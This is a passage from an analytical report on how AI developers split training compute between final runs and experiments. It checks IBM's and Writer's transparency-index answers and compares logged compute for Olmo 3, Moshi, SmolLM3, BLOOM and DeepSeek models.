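IBM reported allocating 37% to data mixture, 17% to hyperparameter tuning, 16% to pre-training, 16% to post-training and 14% to miscellaneous uses. It did not state what total these are percentages of, but its other answers to Stanford CRFM contain enough numbers to test the split. Neither IBM nor the index team published the calculations below, which combine those answers.

The cost of the Granite 3.0 8B model offers one check on these percentages. IBM's $10 million total consists of $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for hyperparameter searches, the final pre-training run, and post-training with its experiments. IBM prices a GPU-hour at $2.25, so the final run's 832,102 GPU-hours come to $1.87 million. If that is the model's part of the 16% for pre-training, the other categories scale in proportion, and data mixture, at 37%, comes to $4.33 million (37/16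 of $1.87 million). The table also shows the GPU-hours in each category if the percentages refer to the 7.7 million GPU-hours that IBM reports for the whole Granite 3.0 family.

| Category | Share | GPU-hours, whole family | Implied cost, 8B model | IBM's stated cost, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | 37% | 2.85 million | $4.33 million | $4 million |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 17% | 1.31 million | $1.99 million | $2 million |
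| Pre-training | 16% | 1.23 million | $1.87 million | $2 million |
| Post-training | 16% | 1.23 million | $1.87 million | $2 million |
| Miscellaneous | 14% | 1.08 million | $1.64 million | not listed |
| Total | 100% | 7.7 million | $11.70 million | $10 million |

Without the miscellaneous category, the implied costs add up to $10.06 million, and each one rounds to the figure IBM gave, so IBM seems to have left miscellaneous compute out of its cost. Including it would raise the model's cost to nearly $12 million and lower the final pre-training run's share from about 20% to 16%.

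The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because IBM rounded its costs to the nearest million and any data share from 30% to 38% would also have come out at $4 million. IBM probably also calculated the costs and percentages from the same records, in which case any error in the records would affect both. The index also accepts estimates for the past year, but the match suggests that IBM's percentages describe the Granite 3.0 project.

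#### Whether the pre-training share fits the family

The cost test scales up from the 8B run alone, so it does not use the 7.7 million GPU-hours. Checking that total requires the hours for the rest of the family. *IBM Granite Language Models* (2024) lists three other models: a 2B model and two that use only part of the network for each token, with 800 million and 400 million active parameters. IBM's answers to the index give GPU-hours only for the 8B model, but the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives an estimate for the others.

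IBM's model card lists 10 trillion training tokens for each of the two models that use only some of their parameters per token. If the 2B model trained on 12 trillion, like the 8B, training these three models took about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 318,000 GPU-hours at the throughput IBM measured for the 8B run. Adding the 8B run brings the family's final pre-training to 1.15 million GPU-hours, which is 15% of 7.7 million, compared with the 16% IBM reported.

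The figures agree closely. The final runs account for nearly all of IBM's "pre-training" category, leaving only about 80,000 GPU-hours for anything else. IBM must therefore have counted most trial runs and ablations for pre-training in other categories, such as data mixture, hyperparameter tuning or miscellaneous.

This makes it possible to estimate how much of IBM's compute was experimental. IBM does not separate final runs from experiments in its post-training category. Final runs made up about 16% of the family's compute if nearly all post-training compute went to experiments, and about 32% if nearly all of it went to final runs. Experimental compute, including data work, was therefore between 68% and 84% of the total, assuming that the miscellaneous category contains no final runs.

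Wan and colleagues summarise IBM's costs as 40% data, 40% research compute and 20% final training. They count all post-training as research, including any post-training that produced the released weights. They also separate data from research compute, although IBM priced both by the GPU-hour.

#### What "data mixture" probably includes

Data mixture is IBM's largest category by far, at 2.85 million GPU-hours. At IBM's measured throughput, that would be enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens 40 times. IBM may have used that much compute to compare mixtures, but its cost answer labels the matching $4 million "data processing", which suggests the category covers more than choosing data proportions.

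IBM's description of its data pipeline supports this. IBM used language models to score training examples for difficulty and quality, and it generated synthetic data with five models, including Mixtral-8x22B, which is much larger than any Granite 3.0 model. If the 37% includes this work, mixing experiments may account for only a small part of that figure. But IBM made the synthetic data mainly for post-training, so it may have counted the compute used to generate it there instead.

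The hyperparameter category is easier to define, but it is also large, at 1.31 million GPU-hours. That is more than Li and colleagues used for all the grid searches behind the Step Law. IBM may have tuned on larger models, varied more settings or repeated the search for each model in the family.

#### The length of the final run

One of IBM's answers does not fit the others. The company reports that it trained the 8B model on 768 H100s over 120 days. Running them continuously for that long would take 2.2 million GPU-hours, but IBM reports 832,102, which is enough for only 45 days.

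IBM may have counted calendar days, including long pauses, or it may have used all 768 GPUs for only part of that time. Companies are supposed to report the continuous duration under the indicator's instructions, so an answer that includes long pauses is misleading. The cost and the pre-training share are both consistent with 832,102, so the mismatch more likely comes from the 120 days.

If the larger number were right, the 8B run would have cost about $5 million and taken 29% of the family's reported GPU-hours instead of 11%. IBM also calculated its energy (757 megawatt-hours), carbon and water figures from the 832,102 GPU-hours, so all three would be too low by a factor of 2.7. The scorers recorded "120 days; 832k Nvidia H100 GPU hours" and awarded the point.

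IBM's total of 832,102 GPU-hours appears to leave out post-training, although the indicator for the final training run is meant to cover all stages of training. In its cost answer, IBM attributes $2 million to the "final pre-training run", which matches 832,102 GPU-hours at IBM's price per GPU-hour, and pre-training on 12 trillion tokens accounts for all of the FLOP it reports. The total is also for Granite 3.0, although the index scored Granite 3.3, so none of the compute totals include what IBM used to get from 3.0 to 3.3.

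### Writer's split

Writer's answer comes closer to a split by team:

- Pre-training infrastructure: 40%
- Domain fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback: 25%
- Research and ablation studies: 15%
- Red-teaming and evaluation: 10%
- Deployment optimization: 5%
- Alignment and safety auditing: 5%

Domain fine-tuning means training the model further for fields such as finance, law and healthcare, and red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Unlike IBM, Writer lists safety work separately, but its figures are harder to reconcile. As with IBM, the checks below are this report's own arithmetic on the company's answers.

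Palmyra X5 has 50 billion active parameters, and Writer pre-trained it on 4 trillion tokens. Using the standard formula, the company calculated that the final run took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To estimate the total including experiments, it went through its job logs and applied the same formula to each run that informed the model, which gave 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This method is in principle better than IBM's, which assumes that every GPU-hour did the same amount of arithmetic. By these figures, the final run used 4% of the total compute, and experiments used 24 times as much as the final run.

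Writer's answer about cost suggests the opposite. The company puts the model's cost at $7–8 million, with $6 million for "compute" and about $1.5 million for "R&D", and defines neither term. Wan and colleagues take the $6 million to be the cost of the final run, which makes it 80% of the total. But Writer reports 340,000 GPU-hours for that run, so if they are right, the company paid nearly $18 per GPU-hour, about eight times the market price that IBM assumed. At IBM's price, the final run would have cost about $765,000.

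| Basis | Final run's share |
|---|---|
| Writer's FLOP totals | 4% |
| GPU-hours at $2.25, as a share of the $6 million for compute | 13% |
| Compute allocation, if all pre-training infrastructure is the final run | 40% |
| Costs as Wan and colleagues read them | 80% |

Different definitions could explain some of this spread. "Pre-training infrastructure" may include trial runs as well as the final one. If the percentages are shares of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that category took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so pre-training trials would have used nine times as much compute as the final run. This is hard to reconcile with the separate 15% for research and ablation studies, which would probably include many of those trials. The allocation could also be a quota or an estimate for the past year, which would make it a share of some other total. Measuring it in GPU-hours would not help explain the spread, since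 a final run usually makes up a smaller share of GPU-hours than of FLOP.

The total is also difficult to reconcile with the budget. 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 8.4 million GPU-hours even if H100s ran at their peak 16-bit speed. Writer could cover that with $6 million only if it paid 71 cents per GPU-hour, and less at any realistic speed. It rented its chips from the cloud providers Lambda Labs and Amazon Web Services, and free credits or deep discounts might account for part of the difference.

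A tenfold error in the total would explain both problems. If Writer used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, the final run would be exactly 40% of it, the same as the share for pre-training infrastructure. The budget would also fit, because $6 million buys 2.7 million GPU-hours at $2.25 each, and producing 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time requires an ordinary 32% utilization. This is only a guess, and the match at 40% could be a coincidence between two rounded numbers.

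#### The speed of the final run

A misplaced exponent in the total would not explain the unusually high speed implied by the final run's own figures. Dividing 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 340,000 GPU-hours gives 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, which is 99% of an H100's 16-bit peak. IBM measured about a fifth of that speed, and the larger Olmo 3 model ran at 41% of peak when training was going smoothly.

Other details make the 99% utilization even less plausible. Writer says in its answer on energy that the 340,000 GPU-hours include fine-tuning, and adding the 80 billion tokens it used for text fine-tuning raises the required utilization to 101%. Writer also says in one answer that all 512 GPUs are H100s, but in another that they are a mixture of H100s and A100s. The A100 is an older chip with about a third of the H100's peak speed, so any A100s would raise the required utilization further.

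The GPU-hours fit the stated schedule, since 512 GPUs running for four weeks come to about 344,000. But at 41% utilization, the run would have needed about 820,000 GPU-hours and lasted nearly ten weeks. Writer may have trained in an 8-bit number format, which doubles an H100's peak throughput and would bring utilization down to about 50%, but it does not mention the format in its compute answers. If it did not use that format, at least one of the inputs (the active parameters, the tokens or the hours) must be wrong.

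The two companies' energy figures also differ widely. IBM reports 757 megawatt-hours for its run, while Writer reports 140 for a run with twice the FLOP. By these figures, Writer's run would have used less than a tenth as much energy per FLOP. Some of that gap comes from the GPU-hours, and the rest comes from the assumed power draw, which is 0.4 kilowatts per GPU for Writer and 0.91 for IBM, both including data-centre overhead. Writer received full marks for compute despite these discrepancies because it had answered every question and explained its methods.

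### Whether headcount can stand in for compute

Companies seem more willing to publish staff numbers than compute. Stanford CRFM reports that AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that makes the Jamba models, wrote "Not Disclosed" for its compute allocation, training compute and cost, although it had reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute in the 2024 edition. It did break down its 60-person model team: 31 people in pre-training and post-training, 13 in serving and infrastructure, 8 in data and 8 in evaluation.

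Writer's answers show why such numbers are a poor substitute. The company matched three groups of staff to its compute categories:

| Writer's staff | People | Work | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning operations | 2 | pre-training infrastructure, deployment optimization | 45% |
| AI researchers | 8 | fine-tuning, research and ablations | 40% |
| Content analysts | 4 | red-teaming, evaluation, safety auditing | 15% |

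The other eight people on its list, five of them software engineers, have no compute category. Among the rest, each person in operations accounts for 22.5% of the compute and each content analyst for less than 4%. A long pre-training run uses hundreds of chips but needs few people to monitor it, whereas much of red-teaming is thinking up attacks and reading the results.

IBM's headcount is also out of proportion to its compute. Its model training group has 5% of the team's headcount, while the pre-training category alone has 16% of the compute. The model safety group has 26% of the headcount but no corresponding compute category. If IBM's safety staff used as much compute per person, relative to their colleagues, as Writer's content analysts, their share of compute would be well below 26%, but the two companies may divide safety work quite differently.

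AI21's count of 31 people in pre-training and post-training therefore does not show how much compute those stages used. The company also counts them as a single group, so even if compute were proportional to staff, the figure would not show how it was divided between the two stages.

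## Measured records from openly documented projects

Job logs show the split in compute more directly than headcounts or questionnaires do. Adding up the GPU-hours of every run requires no assumptions about prices or chip speed, although someone still has to decide which runs were final and which were experiments. A few developers of openly released models have published such totals or shared their logs with researchers.

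### Olmo 3

Morrison and colleagues counted the GPU-hours that the Allen Institute used on its H100 cluster to develop Olmo 3. They listed the final runs behind Think, a version of the model that reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, a version that answers directly. They counted all other GPU-hours as experimental.

| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Experiments | Experimental share of stage | Stage's share of project |
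|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% | 48.9% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% | 29.8% |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 299,635 | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% | 3.6% |
| Preference tuning | 67,269 | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% | 0.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating weights | 503,049 | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% | 6.0% |
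| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 909,581 | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% | 10.9% |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% | 100% |

Experiments took 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy. Morrison and colleagues conclude that reporting only the final runs would understate the environmental impact about fivefold. The multiple is 5.2 for energy and 5.6 for GPU-hours. For carbon emissions, it is 6.6 if the total also includes the synthetic data work on Frontier and the manufacture of the chips.

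The experimental share is above 91% in every post-training stage, but these stages are small. Preference tuning took less than 1% of the project's compute. Work on the base model, in the first two rows, accounts for 76% of all experimental GPU-hours.

Small proxy models probably account for little of the 2.79 million GPU-hours used in pre-training experiments. The largest of the team's small-scale experiments, with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, takes about 410 GPU-hours at the speed of the final run, so the team would have needed about 6,800 of them to use that much compute. Longer trials of larger models seem a more likely explanation, but the study gives one experimental figure per stage and does not separate failed runs from searches or ablations.

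#### Where the count is uncertain

The list of final runs omits several 7-billion-parameter "RL-Zero" models that the Allen Institute released, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Their GPU-hours must be either counted among the experiments or missing from the total.

The study's figure for the larger Think model's final reinforcement learning may also be too low. It is 95,900 GPU-hours, or about 18 days on 224 GPUs, whereas Ettinger and colleagues report about 5 days for the first release and another 21 days on 224 GPUs for the updated version, Olmo 3.1. If the study counted the missing hours as experiments, and the first 5 days also used 224 GPUs, the experimental share of reinforcement learning is up to three percentage points too high. For pre-training the larger model, the study's figure is about 8% above the one implied by the days and GPU counts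 in the technical report. None of these gaps would change the overall pattern.

A bigger omission is the synthetic data work on Frontier. Olmo 3 also kept Olmo 2's tokenizer and most of its architecture and training settings, but the count excludes whatever the Allen Institute spent on choosing them during the earlier project.

#### Why post-training takes so many runs

Post-training runs are short enough to repeat. Preference tuning for the larger Think model took 661 GPU-hours, so a team can try dozens of versions. Pre-training the same model took nearly 1,600 times as much, and a team can rarely run it a second time.

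Another reason, according to Ettinger and colleagues, is that the theory of post-training is less developed, especially for reinforcement learning. For pre-training, developers can use formulas such as the Step Law to predict good settings from small runs, but the Olmo team had to search for post-training settings by experiment for each base model.

Each stage also brings its own data, settings and design choices. Morrison and colleagues count at least six development cycles in the Olmo 3 pipeline, compared with one for a model that is only pre-trained. For reinforcement learning, the team had to work out how to generate and reward answers, as well as tune the usual hyperparameters.

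Tuning the learning rate seems to have been a small part of the fine-tuning experiments. The two runs the team discarded from its sweep on the larger model used about 18,000 GPU-hours, or 6% of the experimental compute for fine-tuning. The other 260,000 GPU-hours would be enough to repeat the smaller model's main fine-tuning run 108 times. Much of that probably went to testing different training examples, since Morrison and colleagues name data recipes among the main reasons for repeated runs.

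Each reinforcement learning experiment can also use a lot of compute. The experiments in that stage used about 1.3 million GPU-hours, more than pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model. Teaching a model to reason takes far more reinforcement learning than teaching it to answer directly. The larger Think model, which reasons, trained on about 18.7 billion tokens in this stage, while the larger Instruct model, which answers directly, trained on 564 million. After the fine-tuning stage that both versions share, Think's final post-training used 17 times as much energy as Instruct's, and generating answers accounted for 87% of Think's total.

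Testing adds to the compute used because reasoning models write long answers to benchmark questions. According to Ettinger and colleagues, evaluating checkpoints (saved versions of a model) takes a larger share of compute in post-training than in pre-training.

#### What the $2.75 million covers

The technical report's own cost figure is based on calendar time instead of job logs. Ettinger and colleagues priced 56 days at $2.75 million. The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training about 9, so post-training accounts for 16% of the cost.

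That share includes reserved GPUs that were not doing final training. Fine-tuning took about two days, or 49,000 GPU-hours across all 1,024 GPUs, but the two runs the team kept used only 18,000. Preference tuning needed only 64 GPUs per job but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The $2.75 million therefore covers the final runs, some discarded runs and some idle time, but none of the earlier work on the recipe. It is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the training once the recipe is known.

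### The Allen Institute's earlier models

The same group had published a similar count for its previous models in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), which covered models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. The group logged 813 development runs. To measure energy, it recorded the power draw of one server in each run several times a second and multiplied by the number of servers.

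The 2025 paper reports that development used 459 megawatt-hours and the runs it classed as final used 913. It correctly describes development as about 50% of training, meaning that development used half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the total. The Olmo 3 study cites the same result as 50% of total compute, which understates how much development's share has grown. Measured by energy, that share rose from 33% to 81%.

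The definition of a final run also differs. The 2025 list includes six models that the Allen Institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting their 84 megawatt-hours as experimental raises the experimental share to 40%.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the greater number of stages in the Olmo 3 pipeline. Their table only partly supports this. Excluding post-training, experiments would still make up 79.5% of Olmo 3's remaining GPU-hours, less than three percentage points below the figure for the whole project. Mid-training was also not new, since the 2025 count already included experiments with mid-training recipes.

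The larger change was in experiments, which rose tenfold, from 680,000 to 6.85 million GPU-hours. Final runs grew by only about half, from the roughly 970,000 GPU-hours that remain when experiments are subtracted from the 2025 paper's total of 1.65 million. Post-training may still have contributed indirectly, because for Olmo 3 the team put instruction data and reasoning examples into mid-training and judged candidate mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training.

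### Moshi

Kyutai, a privately funded French research laboratory, built Moshi, a model with 7 billion parameters that holds spoken conversations in real time. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses Kyutai's logs from the nine-month project, which used 3.26 million GPU-hours. The logs cover 3,534 runs on three parts of the system: the main model, a tokenizer that converts speech into tokens and back, and a generator of synthetic conversations for training. Kyutai supplied only the total compute and the final run's compute for the fourth part, Helium, a text model that provided the main model's starting weights.

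The researchers sorted the compute by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Architecture design and hyperparameter tuning | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final models | under 4% |

A run counts as "failed" only if its results were so poor that the team could not use them to choose settings, usually because of bugs, misconfiguration or a bad design. If a run worked but the team later abandoned the idea, it counts as design and tuning. The 10% therefore covers compute used on runs from which the team learned little, not all the compute used on ideas that never reached the finished model.

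Failed runs made up 42% of the logged runs but averaged only about 220 GPU-hours each, because the team quickly cancelled most of them. The 80 ablation runs averaged about 4,500 GPU-hours. The team did most of these after finishing the final model, to test design choices for the published paper. Together with the safety analyses, they took about three times as much compute as the final models.

The categories in the table already include evaluation, because it took place during the runs. Testing the model on evaluation data took 7.2% of the compute, about a quarter of that to generate samples for people to judge. Validation, a simpler check for problems such as overfitting, took another 2.8%.

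#### Novelty and the final run's share

The parts of Moshi differ widely in how much experimentation they needed. Final runs accounted for 15.5% of the compute used for Helium (a fairly standard language model), 3.9% of that used for pre-training the main model, and 0.9% of that used for the speech tokenizer. Helium makes up more than half of the compute used in final runs, so without it their share of the project's compute would fall to about 2%.

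López-Rauhut and colleagues think the novelty of speech-to-speech models explains much of this. Developers of text models can rely on years of published results and on scaling laws that let them test ideas on small models. Few such results existed for speech-to-speech models, so Kyutai had to run more of its experiments at full scale. The data generator, a variant of the main model, fits this explanation. Once the team had built the main model, the generator's final runs took 8% to 11% of the generator's compute.

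Kyutai was also a new laboratory that built Moshi from scratch, so its logs include early exploration of alternative designs, which an established developer might have done in a previous project. This phase used a quarter of all the compute.

The study leaves out collecting, processing and storing data. Its energy estimates assume that GPUs ran at 95% of their rated power in every job, because Kyutai had not recorded actual power use. That assumption does not affect the shares of GPU-hours.

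### SmolLM3 and BLOOM

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, reports a much smaller share for experiments. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and trained on 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives this account of its pre-training:

| Work | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Pre-training ablations | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
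| Mid-training ablations | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 |
| Total | | | 437,760 |

Experiments and debugging took 37% of the total. The last category includes an abandoned start to the main run, which the team restarted after 1 trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem. At the speed of the final run, those tokens would have taken 2.7 days on 384 GPUs, which matches the three days in the table.

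These figures come from multiplying the number of GPUs by days, so they are less exact than job logs. The accompanying text gives 20 days of pre-training ablations instead of 15, which would raise the experimental share to 40%. The table also omits post-training and some later stages of the final model. For example, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes another 100 billion tokens of training on long documents, but at the main run's speed these would add only about 1% to that run's GPU-hours.

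The team ran more than 100 ablations. Its standard test, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens, took about 300 GPU-hours. Other tests trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which would take about 2,500 GPU-hours at the main run's speed. The team could run fewer tests because it already had a working recipe from SmolLM2, its previous model.

Attempts to measure the resources used in experiments go back further. López-Rauhut and colleagues credit Strubell and colleagues (2019) with arguably the first such estimate for a new language model. An early example for a large model is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model that an international group of volunteers trained on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) estimates that the model's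 final training emitted about 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The model's technical paper, *BLOOM* (2022), estimates that final training caused 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing on Jean Zay. The other 63% came from work such as intermediate training runs and evaluation. López-Rauhut and colleagues instead put the final run at 31% of compute, based on Luccioni and colleagues' work. They note that this figure, too, covers only the part of the project run on the cluster used for final training. The records support a rough split between final training and everything else, but they are less detailed than the Moshi logs.

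### Comparing the projects

The table below counts all compute outside the runs that produced released weights as experimental. This changes the reported share only for the earlier OLMo models, because six of them were not released. The multiplier is total compute divided by the compute used in the final runs.

| Project | Total | Experimental share | Multiplier | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
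| SmolLM3 | 0.44 million GPU-hours | 37% | 1.6 | post-training |
| Earlier OLMo models | 1,372 megawatt-hours | 40% | 1.7 | no separate figures for post-training |
| BLOOM | not stated (share of emissions) | 63% | 2.7 | work outside Jean Zay |
| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 82% | 5.6 | synthetic data work on Frontier |
| Helium (part of Moshi) | about 0.46 million GPU-hours | 85% | 6.5 | data work |
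| Moshi, including Helium | 3.26 million GPU-hours | over 96% | over 25 | data work |

Differences in scope explain some of the spread, but not the gap between SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. Leaving out Olmo 3's post-training, to match the SmolLM3 record more closely, lowers its experimental share only to 79.5%. The Olmo team used 5.2 million GPU-hours on experiments for its base models, 32 times as many as Hugging Face used for SmolLM3, but only about five times as many on final base-model runs.

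Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 both followed earlier models from their own developers, so inherited work can explain only part of the difference in their experimental shares of compute. The Allen Institute built new datasets for every stage of training and developed new methods for choosing data, while Hugging Face tested changes to an existing recipe in a project lasting roughly three months. Even among text models of modest size, the share of compute spent on experiments seems to depend heavily on how much new research the developer chooses to do.

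Applying one project's multiplier to another is risky. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated the impact of training the models in Epoch AI's database. Adding experiments to an estimate built from published final runs requires choosing a multiplier, and using Moshi's instead of SmolLM3's would make the result about 16 times larger.

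### How far the results apply to other developers

The records are strongest as evidence about the projects themselves. They show that experiments can use several times as much compute as the final runs, and unlike outside estimates, they don't depend on assumptions about prices and utilization. Logs of individual runs can also show where savings are possible. In Moshi's logs, 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, so monitoring a few hundred large runs more closely would save far more compute than preventing small failures.

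Other researchers can also check the classification if they have the logs. López-Rauhut and colleagues have put their data online, so a critic could remove the ablations that Kyutai ran after finishing the model. This would barely change the result, because the final models would still account for less than 5% of the remaining compute. Researchers cannot run this kind of test on the stage totals for Olmo 3, because each total combines all the experiments in that stage.

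Large commercial developers may have quite different shares. A company that trains a much larger model can still use small proxies for many decisions, which would lower the experimental share. But it can also run more and larger experiments and several research projects at once, which would raise it. The measured projects don't show which effect is stronger, because even their largest final run, for the larger Olmo 3 model, took only about 10²⁴ FLOP.

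Morrison and colleagues point out that their 82% is consistent with Denain and Wu's estimates from company finances, in which final runs took 10–23% of research and development compute spending, with the rest going to other work. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates cover a company's spending over a period, while the 82% covers a single model family.

The developers in these studies also chose to open their records, and research or open models are central to the work of all of them. This probably affects what they spend compute on. Kyutai ran compute-intensive ablations to support a published paper, and the Allen Institute develops datasets and methods for others to reuse. A company that keeps its methods secret has less reason to run tests for publication, though it still needs to compare designs and check its models for safety. Such a company could still produce the same kind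 of count from its own logs without publishing the methods behind each run.

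## How technical reports divide the final run between pre-training and post-training

Public job logs like those for Olmo 3 and Moshi are rare. Larger developers that do publish compute figures usually give the size of each stage of the final run and leave out the experiments behind it. The best-known example is the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

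| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 95.6% |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 4.3% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | |

DeepSeek states that these costs cover only the "official training" and exclude earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data. The table does not show how large that excluded part was. At the same hourly price, the whole project would have cost about $9 million if DeepSeek's ratio of experiments to final runs had matched Hugging Face's for SmolLM3, and about $31 million if it had matched Olmo 3's.

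The 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training equal about two and a half hours on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs. One reason the figure is so low is that V3 learned some of its reasoning through distillation from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and 5,000 GPU-hours are too few to include that model's training.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built R1, which reasons at length before answering, on the same base model as V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 101,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, an earlier model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Creating fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours and training R1 took 41,000, for a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000.

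The base model took 2.783 million GPU-hours, so post-training is 5% of the combined total if all 147,000 GPU-hours count. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, gives the same percentage. Counting only R1's own 41,000 GPU-hours lowers the share to 1.5%. The larger figure is more informative because DeepSeek drew on R1-Zero's answers to create R1's first fine-tuning examples.

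Nearly all of this compute went to reinforcement learning. The main fine-tuning set has about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, and two or three passes over it would take only about 2,000 GPU-hours at the speed of V3's pre-training. DeepSeek also mentions preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, but the cost table omits them.

### What earned DeepSeek the allocation point

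DeepSeek earned the Foundation Model Transparency Index's point for compute allocation without writing its own report, although Wan and colleagues say it responded to its initial scores. The point was probably based on the cost table in the R1 paper, perhaps combined with the one for V3, because the index team scored R1 and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the R1 paper for several other answers.

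Both tables divide compute by stage, so a reader could work out each team's share only by assuming that one team did all the pre-training and another did all the post-training. The tables also have no entries for safety, evaluation or infrastructure, all of which could use compute without appearing as a stage of training.

The bigger problem is that the tables cover only the official runs and leave out ablations and failed runs, which a team's allocation would include. If post-training needed more experiments relative to its final runs than pre-training did, its share of DeepSeek's total compute would be well above 5%. In Olmo 3, post-training took 9% of the GPU-hours in final runs but 21% of the project's total. The index gave DeepSeek a point for dividing up its compute even though DeepSeek had not published a total that includes experiments.

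### Why reinforcement learning uses compute differently

In pre-training, the text already exists and a model can process all the tokens of a passage at once, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own training material. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. As with Olmo 3, the GPUs are split into two groups, generators and trainers. The generators write the answers, in this case 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. A program scores the attempts, and the trainers adjust the weights to make the better ones more likely. The generators then continue with the new weights.

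Many developers score attempts relative to each other, using a method that DeepSeek introduced:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the problem) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues filter out such problems, but only after the generators have used compute to write the answers.

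Generation also takes a much larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation should be a quarter of the arithmetic if the trainers use every token. In the Olmo 3 logs, it took 64% of the GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. Chips run at low utilization when they write one token at a time, and the trainers may sit idle until the generators finish the longest answers.

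Developers have worked hard to reduce this waste. Khatri and colleagues compared the usual method, in which generators produce answers in large batches, with one that lets them write continuously and updates their weights mid-answer. Both methods reached about the same final performance, but the continuous one needed less compute because the chips spent less time idle.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a generation service that saves every token as the model writes it. The cluster can then interrupt the job for more urgent work and resume it later. Restarting unfinished answers would waste compute and bias the training. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the model would learn to write shorter answers.

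GPU-hours do not measure all of the computation. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments, called sandboxes, at once so that models can run code and use tools during post-training and evaluation. Much of this work runs on CPUs.

Post-training's share is usually smaller in FLOP than in GPU-hours because of its low utilization. If R1's post-training ran at half the utilization of V3's pre-training, its 5% of GPU-hours would be 2.6% of the FLOP.

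### How post-training has grown

Later reports describe much more post-training, but few give figures as complete as DeepSeek's for V3 and R1. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, converts the run to 258,048 GPU-hours, 1.8 times R1's total for post-training.

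The $534,700 for reinforcement learning is only a small part of what it cost to make M1. MiniMax started from MiniMax-Text-01 and first continued its pre-training on another 7.5 trillion tokens. For a model with 45.9 billion active parameters, that takes about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, this stage would have needed about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or $3.5 million at MiniMax's hourly price. Reinforcement learning would then be about 13% of the cost of the two stages together, and less if the total also included the original pre-training of MiniMax-Text-01.

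For its next major reasoning model, DeepSeek gave a ratio instead of GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. If that cost is the 2.66 million GPU-hours used to pre-train V3, post-training took more than 266,000. But V3.2 also had continued pre-training on 944 billion tokens, which would have taken about 170,000 GPU-hours at V3's speed, and the pre-training cost could include those hours.

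#### Grok 4

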